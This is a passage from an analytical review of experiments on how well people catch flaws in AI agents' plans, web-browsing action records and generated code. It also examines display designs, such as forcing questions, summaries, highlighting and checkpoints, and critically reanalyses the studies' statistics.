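Ghosh and colleagues then ran a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the chance of an accurate answer while allowing for differences in reviewers' ability and task difficulty. It also adjusted for participants' earlier questionnaire scores. Compared with the control group, the assumptions group had an odds ratio of 0.45 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75), where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The control group's estimated accuracy of 52 per cent corresponds to odds of 1.08. Multiplying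 by 0.45 gives odds of 0.49, or an accuracy of 33 per cent. Taken at face value, the model implies that the assumptions question made people much worse at judging plans.

| Condition | Rank in raw accuracy | Accuracy in the model, as printed | Accuracy if the model predicts mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 3 | 52% | 48% |
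| What-if questions | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The order in the model is the reverse of the raw order. Adjusting for other variables can reverse a result, but it's hard to see how it could here, because everyone did the same five tasks and the researchers assigned people to groups without regard to their questionnaire scores.

The most likely explanation is that the model's outcome was reversed, so that it estimated the chance of a mistake. This would also explain several other oddities. In the raw figures, people were less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, but the model shows them as more accurate on the flawed plans. It also shows people who scored high on open-minded thinking as less accurate, which would be a strange finding. The appendix interprets the low odds ratio as a sign that the assumptions question made people less likely to be *incorrect* about errors, and calls this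 consistent with the raw results. That is only true if the model predicts mistakes. The sizes of the odds ratios also fit this explanation, because odds ratios from a model with large task effects tend to be further from 1 than those computed from pooled answers.

The control group's accuracy was 52 per cent as printed, or 48 per cent if the outcome is reversed, so about half of its verdicts were right either way. Since people did worse on flawed plans than on sound ones, probably fewer than half of the control participants named a given flaw. These estimates are adjusted and may differ from the raw shares by some percentage points, but they are the best available guide to how well people find planted flaws in a plan without help.

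Even with the direction corrected, it is unclear whether the assumptions question works better than no question. The odds ratio for that comparison has p = 0.002, but the same comparison has p = 0.33 in the appendix's follow-up pairwise tests, which adjust for the number of comparisons. Adjusting for six comparisons could raise 0.002 only to about 0.01. The follow-up tests also give a smaller p-value (0.06) for the assumptions group against the group with both kinds of question, although the model estimates a smaller difference between those two groups, and the no-question and both-question groups are almost the same size. Someone may have mixed up the labels.

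The evidence that the assumptions question led to better judgments than the what-if questions is fairly good, if one accepts the reversed coding and leaves aside the dropouts. The comparison with no question matters more to a company deciding whether to add such a question to its product, but for that comparison the raw tests found nothing significant and the model's results are inconsistent. The paper's abstract calls the assumptions question the most effective at reducing over-reliance, which this evidence is too weak to support. Rerunning the model with the correct outcome variable would clear up much of this. Sarkar's *Publications & related shenanigans*, a list he updated in September 2026, doesn't include the experiment among his papers of 2025 and 2026, so it gives no sign of a corrected version.

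### Whether people read the plan

Participants who never looked at the plan could find a flaw only through its consequences in the draft. The twelve interviews give some idea of how often people skipped the plan. The interviewees thought aloud while they did the warm-up, the reviews task and the essay task, and they repeated the last two under different conditions.

Before any forcing question appeared, four of the twelve participants read the plan first and used it to judge the draft. Five started with the draft, and the other three consulted the plan when they needed it. Seven opened the source document only after the AI had produced its plan and draft, so they saw the AI's version of the reviews before they read the reviews themselves.

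Twelve people are too few to estimate how common each habit is, and the layout encouraged them to skip the plan because the draft they were supposed to hand in was already there. Reading the draft first is a reasonable use of limited attention. People seem to do much the same when they check an agent's completed work. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people each worked through five multi-step tasks with an agent. They typically began by comparing the final screenshot with the result they expected, and they went on to look for the faulty step in 35 of the 40 trials. In three trials with the cooking game Overcooked, they saw that the result was wrong but could not identify the first error, because the agent had carried on and they had expected it to correct itself later. Someone who notices an odd step in a plan might likewise expect later steps to correct it.

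The forcing questions made interviewees who had started with the draft or ignored the plan open some of its steps, and many of them also went back to the source document. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a question might help by getting people to read the plan at all. Testing that would require another control group that has to open each step but answers no questions. The control group in the online experiment could click "Proceed" without looking at a single step.

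Reading more closely doesn't always reveal the planted flaw. One interviewee skimmed the draft about the app reviews and was unsure how to start checking it. After seeing the assumptions question, they returned to one of the steps and concluded that the AI was relying on information missing from the source document. Ghosh and colleagues rightly present this as a case of a vague impression turning into a concrete critique. But the planted flaw was the emphasis on praise, so that critique alone would have counted as a miss in the online experiment.

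In many products, users see the plan before any work exists, so they can't start with the draft. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), by Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, including Sarkar, describes a plan mode of this kind for Microsoft Excel. The agent asks clarifying questions, presents a plan, and edits the spreadsheet only after the user agrees. In the reviews task, by contrast, participants could compare a cheerful 521-word draft with a long list of complaints. Someone approving the plan in advance would have had only the nine words of step 5 to go on. She would also have had much less to read, and might have read it more carefully, so the detection rate for plans shown on their own could be lower or higher than in this experiment.

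## Long action records: how presentation changes the errors people find

The action record of a web-browsing agent gives people far more to check than the short plans in the writing experiment did. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with twelve people in each, on how well people spot errors in such records and whether a better display helps. Their final design made people faster and more confident, but it did not help them find more errors. The agent made all the errors itself, so none were planted. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had some experience with AI agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

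### What people missed in the full record

The agent, Magentic-UI, proposes a plan that the user can edit, then works through it in a browser. The text record has an entry for each action and a summary for each group of actions. Beside this record, the user can watch the live browser or go back through screenshots. In the first study, each participant had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant in a shopping cart, save all the tuna appetisers from a recipe website to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

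The result was wrong in one of nine finished attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. These are not detection rates, because participants could change the plan or take over the browser, and a task could still fail after someone had noticed the problem.

Most of the errors were small. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items as added to the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the record. In the recipe task, the agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed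 this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Length explains part of this. Participants found the record repetitive and hard to come back to after doing something else. But a shorter record could have hidden the same errors. Many participants concentrated on the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong, and a total doesn't show whether a ticket price in it was guessed. The record also lists only what the agent did, so recipes it never looked at don't appear. People overlook omissions in other material too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in an AI's reasoning about images and found that readers had the most trouble with missing premises. Sometimes people in the aquarium task saw a problem and let it go. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm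 just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to summarise the record

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. The full record was always available next to the summary.

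Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged nine finished answers to web research questions. Two of the three answers they saw with each display were wrong. For one question, the agent had to find gyms within five miles of the Mothman Museum in West Virginia. It listed five, but only two qualified.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
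|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 |

The ranking is uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, and each display came with its own questions, so the specification display may have had easier ones. The scoring also differed between displays. When participants answered that they had insufficient information, the researchers counted this as right for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the other displays.

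When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One said the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This matters for plan review because a plan shows only the process. The flowchart, the display most like a plan, had the lowest recognition rate. One participant thought it could expose an error only if a step rested on a wrong overall assumption.

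Checking was also slow. People took almost nine minutes per answer with the specification display, although they had estimated that doing those tasks themselves would take about seven. The comparison is rough because their times included thinking aloud and the scale for estimates stopped at "10+". Still, a user who expects checking to take as long as the task has little reason to check. Participants liked the full record least, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking put it first.

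### Faster and more confident, with the same errors found

The final interface combined the most useful parts of these displays. It listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross next to each requirement. Clicking an assumption or requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot in the record, with the important parts highlighted.

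Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the right figure was $265. In another, it named only one of the three Apple board members who met a condition. Participants could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

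People made 35 right judgments out of 48 (73 per cent) with the ordinary record and 37 (77 per cent) with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't print the number of errors found, but it works out at 13 in both conditions from their figures. Nobody rejected a right answer with the new interface, so 24 of the 37 right judgments were acceptances and the other 13 were errors found. With the ordinary record, the average and spread of the confidence ratings for rejected right answers fit exactly two cases, which leaves 22 right acceptances and 13 errors found.

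| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when recognising a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

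The detection rate was 54 per cent either way, and the gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.4 to 2.2 when half a case was added to each count, but that difference also depends on those two answers. The study is too small to rule out a real improvement, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain.

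The new interface's effect on confidence matters more than the time it saved. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were clearly more confident when it was right than when it was wrong (5.05 against 3.64), so a reviewer who felt unsure had good reason to look again. With the new interface, confidence was about the same whether the accepted answer was right or wrong (4.71 against 4.82). In both conditions, about a third of the accepted answers were wrong. A reviewer who stops checking once she feels sure would therefore stop too early more often with the new interface. This comparison uses only 11 wrongly accepted answers per condition, and the lower end of the interval for the increase in confidence is barely above zero, so it needs a larger study.

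The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers placed them by hand based on the agent's account, so if that account wrongly treated a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick next to the error. In a real product, another model would probably have to check the requirements, and its ticks could be more or less reliable. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

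An agent can also deal with hidden assumptions by asking questions before it starts. Participants in the first study liked Magentic-UI's clarifying questions and wanted more. But answering such questions may make people check less afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Two of the three AI answers had a planted flaw, a broken requirement that participants could find by comparing the answer with the instructions.

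Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They spent less time reviewing the AI's answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. They were also more likely to accept a flaw if it was in a part of the decision they had been asked about. For example, someone who has said that she wants a professional to install the lock might see a professional in the answer and overlook that he comes after her deadline. The AI had adapted these answers to the participants' preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effects of being asked and of getting a more personal answer. In a product, though, users get both together. The participants reviewed finished recommendations, but users of the Excel plan mode that asks questions before it presents a plan are in much the same position.

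### Length, detail and the position of the flaw

A wrong step is probably harder to find in a plan of twenty steps than in a plan of five, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by changing the number of steps and keeping the flaw the same. Ghosh and colleagues showed everyone the same plan for each task, so a plan of a different length always came with a different request and a different flaw. The errand plans used by He and colleagues have the same limitation. In *When Should Users Check?*, the agent's tasks had 8, 12 or 16 steps, but the shortest was always online shopping and the longest was always the cooking game.

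Both plan experiments show that people miss flaws in short plans. Because the plans in each experiment were of fixed length, neither can show whether detection falls as a plan grows, or how quickly. Comparing one study's short plans with another's long records doesn't help either, because the people, tasks, flaws and measures also differ.

The missing experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could take the train plan with its Wednesday return, add five, ten or twenty sound steps, and put the wrong step near the beginning or the end. Reviewers would have to name the flaw, because longer plans give them more to object to. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound steps would object to about 10 per cent of sound five-step plans and about 33 per cent of sound twenty-step plans. An approve-or-reject score would therefore make her look better at catching flaws in longer plans.

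Level of detail is a separate question from length. "Book a return journey" is a shorter step than "search for trains on Wednesday evening", but it hides a wrong day or time. A more detailed plan gives reviewers more to read and lets them see more of the agent's errors before it acts. Code-review researchers have varied the size of a change and the order of its files, but this related evidence doesn't settle how detail affects the review of plans.

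The closest experiments on detail showed people an AI's reasoning instead of an agent's plan. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a model's full reasoning with a summary of it. People judged 64.5 per cent of answers correct after reading the full reasoning and 58.5 per cent after reading the summary. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9 per cent were wrong with the full reasoning and 43.6 per cent with the summary. Multiplying these figures gives about 27 wrongly accepted answers in every 100 with the full reasoning and about 26 with the summary. The extra detail made people more willing to accept answers but hardly changed how many wrong answers they accepted.

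It's hard to vary length without also changing the content. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a brief and an extensive version of the same AI's reasoning. The brief version gave only the first sufficient reason, while the extensive one gave three, so readers of the longer text also had more arguments.

Format can matter even when the text is short. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions to arithmetic, general-knowledge and logic problems in six formats. Each solution had about four steps, and some had one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. People preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but in those formats they were worse at finding and locating errors than in plain step-by-step reasoning,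 and they raised more false alarms about sound solutions.

Those formats showed the plan together with the working, so the result doesn't mean that people should skip reviewing an agent's plan. It suggests that companies shouldn't choose a plan display just because users like it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also disliked the full record, even though they ranked it best for checking.

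### Dividing approval into smaller checks

If a long record is hard to check at the end, the agent could stop for approval along the way. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?*, participants usually followed a cycle that the researchers call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. If the final screenshot looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. They reached correction in 33 of the 40 trials. Commonly, the record didn't match what the agent had done. In one case, the record listed a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th.

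The researchers turned this cycle into a model of when the agent should ask. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error up to j) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* where the first error could occur. R is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task after a given step. Diagnosis takes longer the further *m* is from the last confirmed step, and redoing takes longer the further *m* is from the check. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimize the total time.

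In an eight-step shopping task, checking the agent's work partway through can save time if the mistake comes before the check. The researchers assumed that the agent takes 20 seconds to redo each step. If it makes a mistake in step 1 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it has to redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake is in step 8, redoing it takes 20 seconds either way, and the earlier check only adds time.

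To test the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that did shopping, image editing and the cooking game. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent. As the trade-off predicts, they saved about 29 per cent when the error came early and about 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each check took 38 per cent less time because people had fewer new steps to consider. Intermediate checks were preferred by 39 participants, and most of them thought the checks reduced errors.

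This is the only one of these experiments that varies the position of the flaw, but it measures time instead of detection. The model assumes that users recognise a wrong result when they look at it, and that everything before a confirmed step is right. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. If someone misses an error at an intermediate check, the program then treats it as correct, so later checks are less likely to expose it. Smaller checks might still raise the detection rate because people have less to read each time, or they might lower it if people get used to clicking through. Six of each participant's seven trials had an error, so they had little chance to get used to approving sound work.

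The agent was also quite unreliable. The researchers assumed it would get each image-editing step right 91 per cent of the time, so it would complete all twelve steps correctly only 32 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would do so 89 per cent of the time. Frequent checks would then mostly interrupt work that was going well, so the model schedules fewer. The model accounts only for time, however, so payments and file deletions would need a separate rule.

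### Highlighting suspect passages

A display can show people where to look instead of asking them to read less or more often. In 2024, researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture described a field experiment on this in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. Chakraborty (2024), then Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that the participants were 140 research professionals at the firm. Each wrote two summaries of company profiles using text from ChatGPT.

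One group saw the text without highlighting. A second saw possible errors in orange and a list of missing information in blue. A third also saw purple highlighting on passages that matched the prompt or other sources. The group without highlighting found 17 per cent of the omissions, compared with 54 per cent for the two-colour group and 48 per cent for the three-colour group. The group without highlighting also missed more errors than the others, by 31 per cent in the first summary and 10 per cent in the second. The three-colour group took 43 and 61 per cent longer than the group without highlighting, but the increase for the two-colour group was not statistically significant.

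These gains are close to the best that highlighting can do, because the tool didn't exist yet and people had helped to mark the text. They show that people act on a warning. The researchers also planted errors without highlighting them. The detection rate for those errors would show whether people still check unmarked text, but the article doesn't report it separately. A low rate would be a serious drawback, since a real tool will miss some errors.

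The participants with highlighting were no more likely than the others to agree that they had become more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as evidence that people overestimate their ability to find errors. The survey question can't show that, because it didn't ask how many errors participants thought they had found. The answers would fit equally well if highlighting helped people correct one text without teaching them anything for the next.

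Later work gives some support to marking possible errors. In *QE4PE* (2025), people corrected machine translations that contained critical errors inserted by the researchers. They edited 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors with highlighting. Most of the highlighting methods marked more than 62 per cent of the inserted errors and only one marked them all, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on perfect marking.

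Highlighting that shows support for an answer seems to work differently. In *HoT* (2025), language models highlighted the facts from a question that their reasoning used. With these highlights, people judged answers about 15 seconds faster but recognised fewer of the wrong ones, only about 55 per cent. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface, which marked what the agent had supposedly done right, also came with faster decisions and misplaced confidence. None of these highlighting experiments used an agent's plan. The equivalent there would be to mark a step the model is unsure of, or a requirement that no step covers.

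## Coding agents: hidden defects in work that passes its checks

Programmers who use a coding agent can run automatic tests on the finished code, and a pass reassures them much as the green ticks did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and silent defects get past them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects in an agent's finished code rather than in a plan. The 36 programmers could run the code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 defects and handed in the rest, usually with high confidence.

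### Six functions and an incomplete check

Each participant used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, for jobs such as totalling members' bills or building class rosters. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could reread the task, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. They also had to run a set of hidden checks and get a pass before handing in each function. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

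Two of the six functions were correct, and two had a silent defect that passed the checks. The other two failed the checks, and a comment beside the failure named the problem. Participants did three functions, one of each kind, saw how their solutions turned out, and then did three more. One silent-defect task has no recorded outcome, which leaves 71 outcomes instead of 72.

Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as caught only if the participant fixed it. They don't report how often participants changed code that was already correct, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Participants may have introduced errors into some correct functions, as people did with correct errand plans when He and colleagues let them edit the plans.

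### Where the checking stopped

One function had to work out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If the gym charges a member £40 and then refunds it, the total should be zero, but the function returns 40.

Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the defect. A test with a cancelled charge would also pass, because ignoring a cancellation is correct. To find the defect, a participant had to test a charge with a matching refund or read the code that handles refunds.

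The researchers went through messages, test runs and edits to see how far each participant got toward finding and fixing the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required check. In 40 cases they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed it another way in two more cases, for a total of 28 fixes.

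| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| Extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Participant examined a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Participant produced revealing evidence but did not recognise the defect | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant recognised and fixed the defect | 26 |
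| Participant fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

According to the paper's text, the last two fixes came from reading and editing the code. According to a figure caption, one of them came from a generic check, but the counts add up only if the text is right.

In 29 of the 43 missed cases, the participant never examined a relevant risk. People who did produce revealing evidence usually understood it (30 of 35), so the hard part was deciding what to test. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't cover differences between uppercase and lowercase letters, tried that case and saw it fail. Another saw the tests and the required check pass and assumed the solution was correct. Some of the experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated test results as a guarantee.

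The boundaries between these stages are approximate. One researcher coded the participants' messages and test code, and a second coded about a quarter of them and agreed in 75 per cent of cases. The number of fixed defects doesn't depend on that coding.

### Differences between tasks, rounds and programmers

The overall rate of 39 per cent conceals a wide spread between functions.

| Function | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) | Average time |
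|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops people from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
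| Tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

A different choice of six defects could easily have produced an overall rate of 20 or 60 per cent. The table also can't show what makes a defect hard to catch, because each function had only one. The wording of the task might matter, though this is speculation. The billing task mentions refunds, so trying one is an obvious test, whereas participants have to think up the case of a class that starts at the minute another ends.

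Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks (92 and 91 per cent), but more of those checks concerned a relevant risk. They also read the results better, recognising the defect in 11 of the 15 cases with revealing evidence in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After allowing for differences between the functions, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. The improvement may be due to practice, or to the results shown between rounds, which could have taught participants that the study contained traps.

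Programming skill mattered too. Self-described beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of that difference is uncertain. People with more experience of AI agents did not fix detectably more of the defects.

### Confidence and time

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the defect (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. The programmers' confidence was therefore a poor guide to which code to inspect again.

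Time spent was a better indicator of whether participants dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they did and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing and rerunning the code, so it overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking. Functions that took participants longer did not have more fixes. The billing function took the least time and had the most fixes, while the class-times function took 8.7 minutes and had one.

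Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them gave the fixed one the higher rating. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a bug may have made them feel they had checked more thoroughly.

The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and keyboard use. The eye and heart measures didn't reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Participants spent 62 per cent of the time without typing when they fixed a defect and 43 per cent when they missed it, which would fit with stopping to read or think. A product that treated frequent clicks and messages as a sign of careful review could therefore rate the more careful reviewers as less careful.

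### The short effect of a visible failure

Overall, seeing the agent fail did not make participants more careful with its later work. They fixed 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 per cent of those that came after it. But the order of the tasks seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between.

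Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made participants more alert and that one success was enough to undo this. They call the evidence suggestive, and it is limited. Only six people had the correct function in between, and they account for all 11 cases, so a few weak programmers in that group could have produced much of the gap. The researchers' test, which allows for repeated answers from the same person, gives p = 0.046, barely under the usual threshold.

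The counts are also off by one. The 12 and 1 fixes after a visible failure add up to 13, but 40 per cent of 35 cases is 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate becomes 2 of 11, and Fisher's exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.14.

Fading alertness also doesn't easily explain the fall to 9 per cent, because it should have returned the rate to about 39 per cent, the level before any failure. Perhaps a success straight after a failure reassures people more than a success alone, but the drop could equally be due to chance in a small group. A larger experiment could settle this by varying the number of correct functions between the failure and the defect.

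### Judging a short statement of what code should do

Some researchers propose that programmers review short statements of what the code should do instead of the code itself. These statements are closer to a plan than finished code is. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this with assertions, single lines of code stating a condition that must hold after a function has run. The flaws occurred naturally, in assertions that language models had written in earlier work. The researchers chose 26 functions that each had one correct and one incorrect assertion.

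For example, one function returns the items that two lists share, listing each item once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it correctly returns a single 1. The incorrect assertion compares that result with a list containing 1 twice, so it fails. Among participants who saw this assertion, 10 per cent recognised that it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

In all, 86 Python programmers judged ten assertions each. They accepted 73.9 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones. That gives a detection rate H of 0.49 and a false alarm rate F of 0.261, so

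d′ = z(0.49) − z(0.261) ≈ −0.025 + 0.640 ≈ 0.62

and the bias c is about 0.33. These programmers could tell right from wrong to some extent, but less well than the invented reviewer with a d′ of 1.10, and they leaned towards acceptance about as much as she did. They only had to answer yes or no, so some of the 49 per cent may have rejected an incorrect assertion for a mistaken reason.

As in the coding-agent experiment, participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct. They took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They did not have to repair anything, so this difference supports the view that finding a flaw takes extra time.

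Most assertions came with a plain-English comment describing them. Comments did not significantly improve participants' judgements, even when they described the assertion exactly. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants judged 54 per cent of assertions correctly, significantly worse than with exact comments, yet they were more confident than with no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99). These results bear most directly on plans, because a plan written in smooth English may also leave out a detail that matters.

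Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the description piece by piece. When they judged an assertion wrong, they often worked through an input that would break it (18 of 29 times), but in 14 of those 18 cases they already suspected a problem. People seldom looked for a counterexample without such a suspicion, which may also be why so many participants in the coding-agent experiment stopped at generic checks.

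Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers judged assertions better than less experienced ones. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer or subtler mistakes, so the 49 per cent figure may not hold for them.

### Planted suggestions while typing

A programmer using code completion reviews much less work at a time, often a single suggested line. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool for students that sometimes suggested a line that conflicted with the student's goal, such as subtracting one from a counter instead of adding one. The 55 students had an hour to work on one programming problem and did not know that some suggestions were deliberately wrong. They failed a check if they accepted the wrong line and did not immediately change it.

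Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key failed more checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Some of that correlation is built in, because the planted suggestions count towards the acceptance rate and anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept them too. Still, it suggests that students who accepted many suggestions were not simply choosing the good ones, because then they would have rejected the planted ones.

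Hutchison and colleagues don't report the overall share of planted lines that students accepted, so the detection rate is unknown. Students who failed more checks did only slightly worse on the problem (correlation −0.17). A student can accept a wrong line and correct it later, but a payment sent by an agent is much harder to reverse. The study's strength is that the students were working on their own programs and had no reason to expect a test of their attention.

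### Labels that tell reviewers an AI wrote the code

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 per cent said they require more evidence before approving a code change by an AI than one by a person. For AI-written changes, 55 per cent regarded their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5 per cent for human-written changes. The successful participants in the refund task reasoned this way, so programmers should catch more silent defects if they do it as often as they report.

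Experiments give less reason to think that labeling code as AI-written changes much about how people review it. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a code change labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports a study in which each participant rated four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. Whether the author had used AI did not bias the ratings, but the study did not measure whether participants found the bugs.

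### Flaws in a plan for code

No published experiment appears to have tested how many programmers notice flaws planted in a coding agent's plan before any code exists. Programmers do review such plans. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer describes asking for only a plan, to review it before the agent "goes off and does a ton of work". Another sends the plan to a second AI model, which often improves it. These accounts explain why people value plans, but they don't measure how many errors people miss in them.

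Research on longer written specifications has the same gap. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, a study of writing down what code should do before an agent writes it. The practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but planning and reviewing took more work. They mostly described comparing the specification with the code after a change was complete, when an error in the specification would already be in the code.

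Results from code review may not apply to approvals. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 202 developers, 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey suggests that reading code and approving actions are separate habits, and approving plans may well be a separate habit too.

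Dissanayake and colleagues' functions would suit the missing experiment. One group would review the finished billing code, and another would review a plan with the step "add up each member's approved charges, ignoring refunds and cancellations". That step contains the same defect in one line of English, and a reader could find it by comparing it with the task. The class-times function would be a harder case. A plan to "merge classes in the same room whose times overlap" is correct, and the defect arises only when the agent writes "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Even a perfect reviewer would approve the plan, unless it also stated what should happen to back-to-back classes.

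## Web agents: whether supervisors notice manipulative pages and unsafe actions

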